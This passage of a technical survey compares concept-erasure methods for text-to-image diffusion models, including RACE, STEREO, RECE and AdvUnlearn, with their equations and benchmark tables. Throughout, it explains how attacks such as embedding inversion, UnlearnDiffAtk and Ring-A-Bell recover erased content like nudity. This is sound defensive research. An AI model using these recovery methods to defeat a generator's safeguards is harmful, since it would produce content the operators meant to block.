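Kim and colleagues suspect that RACE helps less with violence and illegal acts because its keywords for them, "violence" and "illegal act", may describe the test pictures less well than "nudity" does. To check, they generated pictures from the I2P prompts with the unedited model and measured how well each set matched its keyword. The CLIP score was 0.658 for nudity, 0.533 for violence and 0.526 for illegal acts, and the improvements followed the same order. Three concepts are too few to establish a relationship, but the explanation fits how the method works. RACE trains on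 a small region around the keyword's embedding, and a prompt that describes a burglary may have an embedding far from that of "illegal act", so the training would not cover it.

The obvious remedy is to erase more names for the concept. Kim and colleagues tried this for nudity by also erasing "nude", "nsfw" and "bare", the three closest terms in CLIP's embedding space. P4D's success rate fell from 49% to 42%, but UnlearnDiffAtk's fell only from 47% to 46%, and the generated images got worse. Three near-synonyms probably cover little that "nudity" doesn't already. Adding words for different kinds of violence might help more, but the experiment didn't include them.

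Yin and colleagues found that violence and illegal activity were hard for every method they tested, which they attributed to the more complex semantic structure of these concepts. Their own method, which retrains the text encoder, lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk to 37.6% for violence but only to 73.5% for illegal activity. Their measure may account for part of the difficulty. For both concepts they used the classifier Q16. Unlike a nudity detector, Q16 only separates harmful pictures from harmless ones, so it would still count an attack as a success if a model with illegal acts erased produced a violent scene instead.

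### Adversarial training as a search

RACE's small region excludes most embeddings, and an attacker who can add a token embedding to the table can choose one outside it. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) reports that embedding inversion still recovered nudity from a RACE model for 83% of prompts. STEREO's own method trains against this kind of attack, but the version of the paper published at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in 2025 describes adversarial training as "a first step rather than the only step".

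STEREO gives two main reasons for discarding the adversarially trained model. First, the model has to resist a growing set of adversarial prompts while still generating everything else well. These demands conflict, so ordinary images get worse as training continues. Second, adversarial training can miss "blind spots", regions of the embedding space that the inner attack never visits, a weakness already known from image classifiers. STEREO therefore uses adversarial training only to find adversarial prompts. It keeps the prompts, discards the damaged model and erases the concept from a fresh copy of the original.

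The search stage alternates between erasure and attack for $K$ rounds. To write down the erasure step, let $\Delta(c)=\epsilon(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,t)$ be the concept direction for a prompt $c$. STEREO splits this into a part parallel to the model's prediction for the prompt, $\Delta^{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $\Delta^{\perp}$, and rescales the parallel part by a constant $\alpha$:

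$$g(c)=(\eta-1)\left(\Delta^{\perp}(c)+\alpha\,\Delta^{\parallel}(c)\right)$$

The split comes from earlier work on the oversaturated colours that strong guidance causes. In round $i$, with $p_u$ as the prompt that names the unwanted concept, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_i}(z_t,t,p_u)-\left(\epsilon_{\theta_i^*}(z_t,t,p_u)-g(p_u)\right)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

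As in ESD, training moves the prediction away from the concept. ESD always computes its target with the original model, but STEREO uses $\theta_i^*$, a frozen copy of the weights from the start of the round. Each round therefore pushes an already edited model further from the concept.

The attack step is embedding inversion. Before training, the original model generates a gallery $\mathcal{G}$ of pictures that show the concept. With the edited weights fixed, the optimiser then learns a new token embedding $v$ that makes the edited model reproduce those pictures:

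$$v_i^*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{G},\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta_i}(z_t,t,[\hat p;v])\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $[\hat p;v]$ stands for a prompt that includes the new token. The error is the same one RACE's attack minimises, but this search is far more thorough. It averages over timesteps and pictures, takes 3,000 steps instead of ten, and places no bound on $v$. Any prompt that contains the new token counts as an adversarial prompt. STEREO adds it to the list and uses it in the next round's erasure, so that the next search has to find something else. Srivatsan and colleagues first considered a simpler list made of synonyms, but after they had erased "church" and its synonyms, embedding inversion still brought churches back.

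### Erasing once from the original weights

After $K$ rounds, STEREO has a list $P=\{p_u,p_1^*,\ldots,p_K^*\}$ that contains the concept's name and the adversarial prompts. It returns to the original weights $\theta^*$ and sets a new target:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)+g(p_a)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}g(p_i^*)$$

The target starts from the original model's prediction without a prompt, adds the direction of an anchor prompt $p_a$, and subtracts the average direction of the adversarial prompts. Srivatsan and colleagues call this objective compositional because it combines prompts with positive and negative signs. In their example, the anchor is "parachute in the sky" and the concept to be erased is "parachute". Subtracting the second from the first leaves roughly "sky", so the model learns to draw the surroundings without the object. Averaging keeps the adversarial prompts from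 overwhelming the single anchor.

Each training step draws a prompt $q$ at random from the list and an anchor from a set of 200 sentences that GPT-4 wrote about the concept in different settings. The loss moves the model's prediction for $q$ to the target:

$$L_{\text{STEREO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,q)-\hat\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Srivatsan and colleagues used $K=2$, $\eta=2$ and 200 training steps for each erasure. They trained the same layers as ESD-x for Van Gogh and those of ESD-u for nudity and objects. Erasing nudity took 41.8 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card, including 34.1 minutes for the search. RACE took 113 minutes on the same card, including the ESD training it starts from.

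The method assumes that the prompts it finds on edited models also produce the concept on the original model, because the final target uses the original model's response to them. If a prompt brought back churches only on the edited model, subtracting its direction in the original would remove the wrong thing. Nguyen and colleagues found such a case when they fitted an edit only to the keys and values of cross-attention. Embedding inversion then found tokens that produced the concept on the edited model but not on the original. STEREO fits both of its losses to the predicted noise instead, which may avoid the problem.

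### STEREO's scores

Srivatsan and colleagues report the following results for their own models, with success rates in percent and CLIP scores multiplied by 100. They tried Ring-A-Bell only on nudity, the concept it mainly targets. The unedited model has an FID of 14.13 and a CLIP score of 31.33.

| Erased concept | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Embedding inversion | FID | CLIP score |
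|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested | 17.0 | 16.19 | 30.76 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested | 9.8 | 16.49 | 30.57 |

These rates are far lower than those for the unedited model, where embedding inversion produced nudity for 94.7% of prompts, and for an ESD model, where it did so for 86.3%. Across all of I2P, the detector counted nine exposed body parts in images from STEREO's model, down from 743.

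STEREO trains against embedding inversion, however, so the results in that column are little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks. Srivatsan and colleagues did use different example pictures for training and testing. For Van Gogh and the tench, they generated 500 images per model, all from a single learned embedding, and another run of the attack might find a better or worse one. STEREO doesn't train against UnlearnDiffAtk or Ring-A-Bell, so the low scores against them are stronger evidence that it resists unfamiliar attacks.

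The nudity figures also depend on what counts as nudity. Srivatsan and colleagues used 95 prompts and counted only exposed genitals, anuses and female breasts. Yin and colleagues tested STEREO on 142 prompts and counted any body part that the detector recognised. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 31.0% of prompts in Yin and colleagues' test, compared with 4.2% in the earlier one, and Ring-A-Bell on 7.8%, compared with 2.1%. Both sets of prompts come from I2P, so the broader definition probably explains much of the gap. The higher figures are more relevant to an operator who wants to prevent partial nudity too.

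Reports of STEREO's effect on utility also disagree. Srivatsan and colleagues report that erasing Van Gogh raised FID by about 2 points over the unedited model. Nguyen and colleagues, who reimplemented STEREO from the paper, found a rise of 11 points, from 17.04 to 28.04. They confirmed its robustness, with embedding inversion succeeding in at most 5% of cases in each of their four categories. Their version may erase more aggressively than the original.

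### What each stage contributes

Srivatsan and colleagues tested their argument that adversarial training should serve as a search by measuring the nudity model at different points and trying the adversarial prompts with other erasure losses.

| What they trained | Ring-A-Bell (%) | Embedding inversion (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search stage, after the first erasure | 71.6 | 89.5 | 13.37 | 30.98 |
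| Search stage, at the end | 0.0 | 54.7 | 50.32 | 22.76 |
| Original weights, ESD's loss with the adversarial prompts | 0.0 | 35.8 | 38.06 | 26.25 |
| Original weights, Ablating's loss with the adversarial prompts | 10.5 | 86.3 | 19.85 | 29.93 |
| Full STEREO | 2.1 | 4.2 | 15.70 | 30.23 |

The search ends with the model that ordinary adversarial training would have produced. Its images are badly damaged, and embedding inversion still succeeds on more than half the prompts, which supports the decision to discard it. These results don't prove that adversarial training always ends this way, because the search stage has no retain set or anchors to protect other images.

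Good adversarial prompts aren't sufficient either, because the result also depends on the loss. ESD's loss pushes the model away from these prompts without giving it an anchor, which ruins the images. Ablating's loss preserves the images much better but leaves the model almost as vulnerable to embedding inversion as plain ESD.

The compositional loss accounts for much of the improvement by itself. Using only the word "nudity" and no adversarial prompts, it lowered the success rate of embedding inversion from ESD's 86.3% to 46.3%. Adding one adversarial prompt lowered the rate to 8.4%, and adding a second lowered it to 4.2%. That last drop, from eight successes to four on 95 prompts, may be chance. The FID rose from 11.58 with no adversarial prompts to 13.09 with one and 15.70 with two, so the second prompt worsened the FID without clearly improving robustness.

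The anchors are meant to protect utility, but they also improved robustness. With two adversarial prompts and one anchor, embedding inversion succeeded on 41.1% of prompts. The rate fell to 32.6% with five anchors, 17.9% with 100 and 4.2% with 200. Over the same range, the FID improved only from 17.28 to 15.70. Srivatsan and colleagues stopped at 200 anchors, but more might have helped, since the success rate was still falling. Receler's mask penalty also improved robustness as a side effect.

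### How many adversarial prompts are enough

Nguyen and colleagues studied why erasing a single prompt fails. They used embedding inversion to learn many token embeddings for the same concept, then erased one of them with Ablating. The others, whose cosine similarity to the erased one was between 0.6 and 1, stopped working as well. When they ran the inversion again on the model after erasure, they found new embeddings that brought the concept back, and these had a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the old ones. They concluded that a concept corresponds to a subspace with several directions, and that an erasure reaches only tokens close enough to the directions it has covered.

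This suggests a way to decide when to stop searching. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the cycle of erasure and inversion and measured how similar each new token was to the subspace spanned by the earlier ones. Once they had three tokens, the average similarity passed 0.6, the level at which tokens had disappeared together in the first experiment. Embedding inversion succeeded in 85.32% of cases when they applied STEREO's final erasure to two tokens, and in 3.21% when they applied it to three.

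The abrupt drop is hard to reconcile with STEREO's results, where a single adversarial prompt was enough to reach 8.4%. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over several concepts and used Ablating for the search, and either choice could change how many tokens are needed. STEREO's list also includes the concept's name, so with $K=2$ it has three entries. Two rounds suffice for nudity but may not for another concept, so an operator would need to check the number for each concept.

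Even a sufficient set of tokens covers only what embedding inversion can find. *VisualErase* (2026) found that STEREO resisted most attacks, but that one called TINA+ still succeeded in 46% to 94% of cases, depending on the concept.

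## The case for solving for the recovering embedding and erasing it in closed form

STEREO spends most of its running time searching for adversarial prompts. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECE, which replaces the gradient search with a formula and completes the whole erasure in about three seconds. This is possible because RECE confines both the edit and the inner attack to the key and value matrices of cross-attention. These matrices simply multiply the conditioning embedding, so linear algebra gives the best edit and the best attack in closed form.

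### Erasure as a least-squares problem

RECE starts from UCE, the method introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023). If the key and value matrices returned for "nudity" what they used to return for an empty prompt, the rest of the denoiser would have no sign that the prompt contained the word. UCE therefore solves for a new matrix $W$ that maps each unwanted concept $c_i$ to the old output for a harmless destination $c_i^*$, which is the empty prompt for nudity and a general word such as "art" for an artist's style.

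In the version that Gong and colleagues use, each key or value matrix is the solution of

$$\min_W\ \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W^{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

The set $E$ holds the concepts to erase and $P$ the concepts to preserve. The last term penalises any change to the matrix. Because the whole expression is quadratic in $W$, setting its gradient to zero gives the minimum in one calculation:

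$$W=W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{E}c_i^*c_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2I\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2I\Big)^{-1}$$

The $\lambda_2$ term also ensures that the inverse exists. With one concept to erase and none to preserve, $c_ic_i^T$ has rank one, so it can't be inverted until the formula adds a multiple of the identity. Gong and colleagues set both constants to 0.1. The edit needs no images or training steps, and it changes only 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters.

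UCE can erase many concepts at once with little effect on other images. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists while preserving 900 others, the FID against real photographs rose only from 14.49 to 15.09, though it reached 72.40 with 500 artists erased. But the edit constrains the matrices only at the embeddings on its list, and UCE leaves much the same gaps as ESD. RECE looks for the most direct of these gaps and closes it with the same formula.

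### Which embedding undoes the edit

Let $W_i^{\text{old}}$ be the original key and value matrices, $W_i^{\text{new}}$ the edited ones and $c$ the embedding of "nudity". RECE's inner attack looks for an embedding $c'$ from which the edited matrices produce what the old ones produced from $c$:

$$\min_{c'}\ \sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2$$

This is another least-squares problem, now with the matrices fixed and the embedding unknown. Its solution is

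$$c'=\Big(\sum_iW_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_iW_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c$$

We call $c'$ the "recovering embedding". The word "nudity" made a UCE model generate only landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but when Gong and colleagues replaced a prompt's conditioning embedding with $c'$, the model generated nude figures again.

A case with one matrix and two dimensions shows how this happens. Let the old matrix be the identity, the concept $(1,0)$ and the destination $(0,1)$, with nothing to preserve and $\lambda_2=0.1$. The UCE formula gives

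$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.091&0\\0.909&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit moves the concept's output from $(1,0)$ to $(0.091,\,0.909)$, close enough to the destination that the erasure looks successful, but the embedding $(11,-10)$ still produces the original output. The edit only divides the concept's first coordinate by 11 and adds to the second. For $(11,-10)$, the division reduces the first coordinate to 1, and the $-10$ cancels what the edit adds to the second, so the output is exactly $(1,0)$.

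### An invertible edit always leaves a way back

The same thing happens in the full model. The two brackets in the UCE formula contain only embeddings, so their product is one matrix $M$ that is the same for every layer, and the edit amounts to $W_i^{\text{new}}=W_i^{\text{old}}M$. The edited model therefore behaves like the original model with its conditioning embedding multiplied by $M$. If $M$ has an inverse, the embedding $c'=M^{-1}c$ gives

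$$W_i^{\text{new}}c'=W_i^{\text{old}}MM^{-1}c=W_i^{\text{old}}c$$

in all the key and value matrices at once. The second bracket is always invertible when $\lambda_2$ is positive, and the first fails to be only by coincidence. (With one concept and nothing to preserve, the dot product of concept and destination would have to equal exactly $-\lambda_2$.) For practical purposes, then, every UCE edit has an exact recovering embedding.

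Erasing $c'$ with the same formula multiplies the matrices by another invertible $M$. The product of two invertible matrices is invertible, so a recovering embedding still exists somewhere else. RECE can therefore only move the recovering embedding to places where the text encoder is less likely to put the embedding of a real prompt, and someone who can set the conditioning embedding freely can still reach the concept.

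### Why RECE keeps the embedding short

Gong and colleagues found that erasing $c'$ as it stands badly damaged pictures of unrelated things. They therefore added a penalty on its length, $\lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$, to the attack's objective, which changes the solution to

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_iW_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_iW_i^{\text{new}\,T}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c$$

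Their justification is a theorem about the case where $c'$ is zero. Every term containing $c'$ then vanishes from the UCE formula, the two brackets become identical, and the edit leaves the matrix unchanged, so other concepts are unaffected. From this case they infer that a shorter $c'$ does less harm.

The formula for the change shows that this inference doesn't always hold. With nothing to preserve, erasing $c'$ from a matrix $W$ changes the output for another embedding $d$ by

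$$W(c^*-c')\,\frac{c'\cdot d}{\lambda_2+\lVert c'\rVert_2^2}$$

The change in the matrix does go to zero as $c'$ shrinks to zero, but it can grow first, because the matrix must change a lot to map a short embedding to the destination's full output. In the two-dimensional case, a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ shrinks the solution from $(11,-10)$ to about $(0.50,-0.41)$. Erasing the long embedding would change no entry of the matrix by more than 0.05, whereas erasing the short one changes an entry by 0.93. The proof of the theorem misses this effect because it bounds only one factor of the change and leaves out an inverse matrix that also depends on $c'$.

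In Stable Diffusion, the penalty helped. As Gong and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, the CLIP score on ordinary captions tended to rise, and the weights and pictures stayed closer to the original model's. The number of nude body parts didn't rise steadily with $\lambda$, though one would expect it to if utility and erasure were in direct conflict. The case for the penalty therefore rests more on this experiment than on the theorem.

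Shortening the embedding also weakens it as an attack. In the two-dimensional case, $(0.50,-0.41)$ points in almost the same direction as $(11,-10)$ but produces only $(0.045,\,0.041)$, less than a twentieth of the concept's old output. The effect was milder in the image model, where the penalised embedding still produced nude figures in the example Gong and colleagues show.

### Repeating the cycle

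RECE first applies UCE to the concept's name. Each round after that has two steps:

1. Solve for the penalised $c'$, comparing the current matrices with the original ones.
2. Erase $c'$ with the UCE formula, sending it to the same harmless destination as the concept's name.

Each erasure edits the weights that the previous round produced. Gong and colleagues write the formula with $W^{\text{old}}$ in the main text, but their appendix shows that the second round multiplies the weights from the first. The attack still targets the original model's output for $c$, so every round looks for the same concept. Because the preservation term holds other concepts to their output after the previous round, not to their original output, small errors can accumulate. STEREO avoids this by returning to the original weights for its final erasure.

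Continuing the two-dimensional case shows what the second round achieves. Erasing $(0.50,-0.41)$ from the edited matrix gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.047&0.036\\1.835&0.235\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is also invertible, and its exact recovering embedding is about $(-4.3,\,33.5)$, more than twice as long as the first one. The concept is therefore harder to reach, but the output for the harmless destination has also shrunk, from $(0,1)$ to $(0.036,\,0.235)$. A larger $\lambda_2$ or a list of concepts to preserve would limit this damage.

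To choose the number of rounds for erasing nudity, Gong and colleagues ran five and generated a picture from the derived embedding before each erasure. The first three pictures showed nudity and the last two did not, so they chose three rounds. They reasoned that further rounds would erase embeddings with little connection to nudity and only harm the model. For artists' styles, they used one round and a much weaker penalty of 0.001.

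Solving with the penalty is a poor test of whether the concept has become unreachable. In the two-dimensional case, doing so after the second edit gives about $(-0.02,\,0.29)$, which restores less than 1% of the concept's old output, although another embedding still restores all of it. The penalty rules out that embedding because it is long, but an attacker has no reason to avoid long embeddings.

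### What RECE achieved on nudity

Gong and colleagues tested RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted exposed body parts in images generated from all the I2P prompts. They then attacked the models with three tools, using nudity prompts that earlier work had selected from I2P. The table gives attack success rates in percent. ESD here means ESD-u, and Ablating is the version that retrains the whole U-Net.

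| Model | Nude body parts | FID to the original's images | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 646 | – | not tested | not tested | 83.1 |
| ESD | 121 | 3.73 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 69.7 |
| Ablating | 95 | 7.87 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 25.4 |
| UCE | 186 | 1.82 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 33.1 |
| RECE | 66 | 2.82 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 13.4 |

The FID here measures the distance to the original model's pictures rather than to photographs, so these scores can't be compared with the ones for STEREO or RACE. RECE moved the model's output somewhat further than UCE but not as far as ESD or Ablating. RECE's CLIP score (times 100) was 30.95, against 31.26 for UCE and 31.33 for the original model.

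RECE's strongest advantage is speed. On one RTX 3090 graphics card the edit took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE, 1,400 for Ablating and 3,720 for ESD. An operator can therefore try several destinations or penalties in minutes.

The extra rounds clearly improved on UCE, removing almost two thirds of the body parts that UCE had left and lowering all three attack success rates by 14 to 20 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, where a 14-point gap is two to three standard errors.

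RECE compares less favorably with plain ESD, which has no adversarial training. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only one more prompt against ESD than against RECE, and P4D succeeded slightly less often against ESD. Gong and colleagues rank RECE first by averaging results from the three attacks, but its lead comes entirely from Ring-A-Bell, which they reimplemented because the original code wasn't public.

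### Objects, styles and broader concepts

RECE improved only slightly on UCE for objects because UCE left little to remove. Gong and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time and prompted each model for the erased object. A classifier recognised it in 0.3% of RECE's pictures on average and in 2.6% of UCE's. UCE had already reached zero in five classes, so they ran no further rounds for those classes.

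A weak penalty can harm classes that were not targeted. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, RECE lowered recognition of garbage trucks from UCE's 14.8% to zero, but recognition of the other nine classes fell from 78.7% to 65.4%. The same setting did not cause such harm when churches were the target. Gong and colleagues chose the penalty for each class after seeing how hard it was to erase with UCE, so the averages reflect some tuning that an operator would have to repeat.

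When used to erase Van Gogh's style, this method changed the pictures produced by prompts for that style more than UCE did. Their distance from the original model's pictures was 0.31, against 0.25 for UCE, on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. It also changed pictures in other artists' styles more, by 0.08 against 0.05, though these should have stayed the same. The only evidence that style erasure withstands attacks is example pictures.

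RECE also did well at erasing a broad list of concepts that included hate, violence and self-harm. After two rounds, 8.5% of images generated from I2P prompts were inappropriate, compared with 35.6% for the original model, 15.6% for UCE and 12.2% for ESD. But these were ordinary prompts, and RACE's results show that broad concepts can return at high rates when someone attacks the model.

### What a linear attack misses in a nonlinear model

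The gap between Ring-A-Bell and the two white-box attacks probably arises because only the white-box attacks use the erased model. Ring-A-Bell's prompts lead to embeddings that carried the concept before the edit, and UCE and RECE change how the matrices respond to those embeddings. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D follow gradients through the edited denoiser, so they can find inputs that still produce the concept.

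RECE's inner attack misses many of these routes because it evaluates an embedding by its keys and values, not by the picture it produces. Reproducing the old keys and values is enough to bring the concept back, but it isn't necessary. An embedding with quite different keys and values may still lead the denoiser to another picture of the same concept, because the softmax and the layers after it are nonlinear and nearly 98% of the U-Net's weights are unchanged. Embedding inversion, for example, isn't tied to the old keys and values because it works from pictures of the concept.

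For example, RECE erases male nudity less effectively than female nudity. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 pictures from the single word "nudity" with the original model, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. The recovering embedding imitates the model's response to that word, so it also mostly represents female nudity. On I2P, RECE reduced female parts from 204 to 8 (96%), but male parts only from 56 to 10 (82%). Gong and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It isn't peculiar to RECE, since Ablating, which doesn't use a recovering embedding, left 19 male parts and only 7 female ones.

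The attack also represents the concept as a single vector, although a prompt supplies one vector per token. The text encoder and cross-attention both mix the tokens, so several words that are harmless by themselves can together describe a nude figure, and RECE's equation has no term for such combinations.

Finally, each round yields only one embedding per concept. The least-squares problem has a single minimum, so unlike gradient descent, the closed-form calculation can't get stuck before reaching it. But a gradient search started from several random points may find several different embeddings. If a concept occupies a subspace with several directions, as Nguyen and colleagues concluded, erasing one embedding per round covers it slowly.

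### A retest with ready-made prompts

Novello and Tonello (2026) retested RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Empty SPACE*, which presents a rival closed-form method that sets most of the cross-attention weights to zero. They used 142 nudity prompts from I2P, 285 prompts from Ring-A-Bell and three sets of 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that produces prompts to get past the model's safety checker. The three sets contain explicit prompts, adversarial prompts, and the adversarial prompts with non-dictionary words removed. The table shows the percentage of images that contained nudity.

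| Prompts | Original | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 66.9 | 39.4 | 17.6 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.2 | 65.3 | 17.9 |
| MMA-Diffusion, explicit | 55.3 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| MMA-Diffusion, adversarial | 71.6 | 61.9 | 20.9 |
| MMA-Diffusion, adversarial, cleaned | 60.1 | 50.3 | 13.7 |

RECE again resisted Ring-A-Bell, with the lowest rate of any method in the comparison. Its lead over UCE was even larger than in the original test, and adversarial prompts worked little better against it than I2P's ordinary ones. The strongest version of Novello and Tonello's own method scored lower than RECE on the other four sets, at 2.8% to 6.3%.

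All of these prompts existed beforehand, and none was found by searching for prompts that defeat the RECE model. The retest therefore supports the favourable part of the original results but does not change the weak scores under UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D.

The researchers also applied RECE to Stable Diffusion XL, whose key and value matrices hold 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. On the I2P nudity prompts, RECE reduced the number of nude pictures from 61 to 23, while UCE left 37. RECE's reduction was 62%, compared with 74% on version 1.5. The researchers tested nudity erasure on the larger model only with these ordinary prompts.

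## The case for hardening the text encoder

Receler, RACE, STEREO and RECE all change the denoiser so that it no longer draws a concept from the conditioning embeddings it receives. Zhang and colleagues leave the denoiser unchanged and retrain the text encoder, so that prompts no longer produce embeddings from which the denoiser would draw the concept. They chose this method, AdvUnlearn, after finding that adversarial training of the denoiser either damaged ordinary pictures or added little robustness.

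### Reasons for choosing the encoder

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 123 million parameters, a seventh as many as the U-Net denoiser, so Zhang and colleagues expected the encoder to converge faster. They also hoped that an encoder hardened on one image generator could replace the encoder in others without further training.

Another reason came from causal tracing, which locates the parts of a network that an output depends on. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that Basu and colleagues traced visual attributes such as style to the first self-attention block of the text encoder. In the U-Net, the same attributes depend on weights spread over many layers, which makes them harder to remove without side effects.

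The encoder is also the only way in for text. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, turn this observation into a bound. With the denoiser frozen, a prompt affects the picture only through its conditioning embedding $z$. If prompts that ask for the concept and prompts that don't lead to the same distribution of embeddings, both kinds must produce the concept equally often. When the distributions differ,

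$$R_{\text{concept}}\le R_{\text{safe}}+\sup_{\eta\in H}\left|\Pr_{\text{safe}}[\eta(z)=1]-\Pr_{\text{concept}}[\eta(z)=1]\right|$$

Here $R$ is the share of pictures that show the concept, and $H$ is a sufficiently rich class of classifiers that predict from $z$ whether the prompt was a concept prompt or a safe one. If the best classifier flags 90% of the concept prompts but also 85% of the safe ones, the concept prompts can produce the concept at most 5 percentage points more often than the safe ones.

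The bound covers an average over a given set of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that still produces the erased concept. AdvUnlearn searches for such prompts during training.

### How AdvUnlearn trains the encoder

Let $T_\theta$ be the text encoder in training, $T_{\theta^*}$ the original encoder and $\epsilon$ the denoiser, which never changes. Let $p$ be the token embeddings of the concept's name. The inner attack learns a prefix $\delta$, a token embedding placed in front of the name:

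$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert\epsilon(z_t,t,T_\theta([\delta;p]))-\epsilon(z_t,t,T_{\theta^*}(p))\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the attack loss of the two-level problem, where training has changed only the encoder. As in Receler's inner attack, the learned vector doesn't have to match any word.

The outer level then trains the encoder on the adversarial prompt $p^*=[\delta^*;p]$. Its loss is the sum of two terms:

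$$L_{\text{erase}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert\epsilon(z_t,t,T_\theta(p^*))-\left(\epsilon(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon(z_t,t,T_{\theta^*}(p^*))-\epsilon(z_t,t)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r\in R}\left[\left\lVert\epsilon(z_t,t,T_\theta(r))-\epsilon(z_t,t,T_{\theta^*}(r))\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term is the ESD loss with the adversarial prompt in place of the concept's name. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises any change in the denoiser's prediction for prompts $r$ from the retain set $R$.

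In AdvUnlearn's erasing term, as Zhang and colleagues write it, the original model's part of the target also uses the adversarial prompt. RACE uses the concept's plain name there, because using the perturbed embedding throughout produced worse images. That risk may be smaller in AdvUnlearn, since its adversarial prompt still includes the concept's name.

One iteration runs as follows:

1. Fill the prefix with random values.
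2. With the encoder fixed, take 30 gradient steps of size 0.001 on the attack loss. Each gradient runs back through the denoiser and the encoder to the prefix.
3. Fix the prefix and compute the erasing term, with $\eta=1$.
4. Draw five prompts at random from the retain set and compute the retain term.
5. Update the encoder's weights to lower the sum of the two terms.

AdvUnlearn discards each adversarial prompt after a single update and starts the next iteration from a new random prefix, whereas STEREO collects its adversarial prompts for a final erasure. Training takes 1,000 iterations, with $\gamma$ set to 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

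Hardening the text encoder takes a lot of compute despite the encoder's small size, because every attack step needs a pass through the full denoiser. Farashah and colleagues put the training time at about 15 hours, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD.

The retain set has 243 prompts. Zhang and colleagues put object class names from an image dataset into the template "a photo of [object class]" and had a language model such as GPT-4 remove prompts related to the erased concept. For an object, they asked the model to find prompts likely to produce that object or any of its synonyms. A prompt can lead to a nude picture without mentioning nudity, so for nudity they asked more broadly for prompts likely to produce sensitive content, such as those that stress attractive clothing or focus on parts of the body.

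### From the denoiser to the encoder

Zhang and colleagues reached the final method in steps, measuring each on nudity with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Network trained | Adversarial training | Retain set | ASR (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| Denoiser (plain ESD) | no | no | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| Denoiser | yes | no | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| Denoiser | yes | yes | 64.79 | 19.88 |
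| Text encoder (plain ESD) | no | no | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| Text encoder (AdvUnlearn) | yes | yes | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Adversarial training of the denoiser lowered the attack success rate by 30 points but clearly damaged ordinary pictures. (The 43.48% isn't a whole number of successes out of 142 prompts, so it may come from a different set or contain a misprint.) Adding the retain set repaired most of the damage but also removed most of the gain in robustness. The remaining advantage over plain ESD was 8 points, or twelve prompts, which could be chance.

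Applying plain ESD to the encoder, without adversarial training, had a very different effect. It cut the attack success rate to five prompts in 142 but raised the FID to 59.10. Every prompt passes through the same encoder weights, and ESD's loss constrains them only at the concept's name, so the encoder's handling of other words probably changed too. Some of the apparent robustness must come from this general damage.

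Applied to the text encoder, AdvUnlearn lowered the FID to 19.34 while keeping the attack success rate to 21.13%. That success rate is 44 points lower than the adversarially trained denoiser's, at about the same FID and with a retain set in both cases. This comparison is the best evidence for moving the training to the encoder, since both models used the same losses and the same kind of inner attack.

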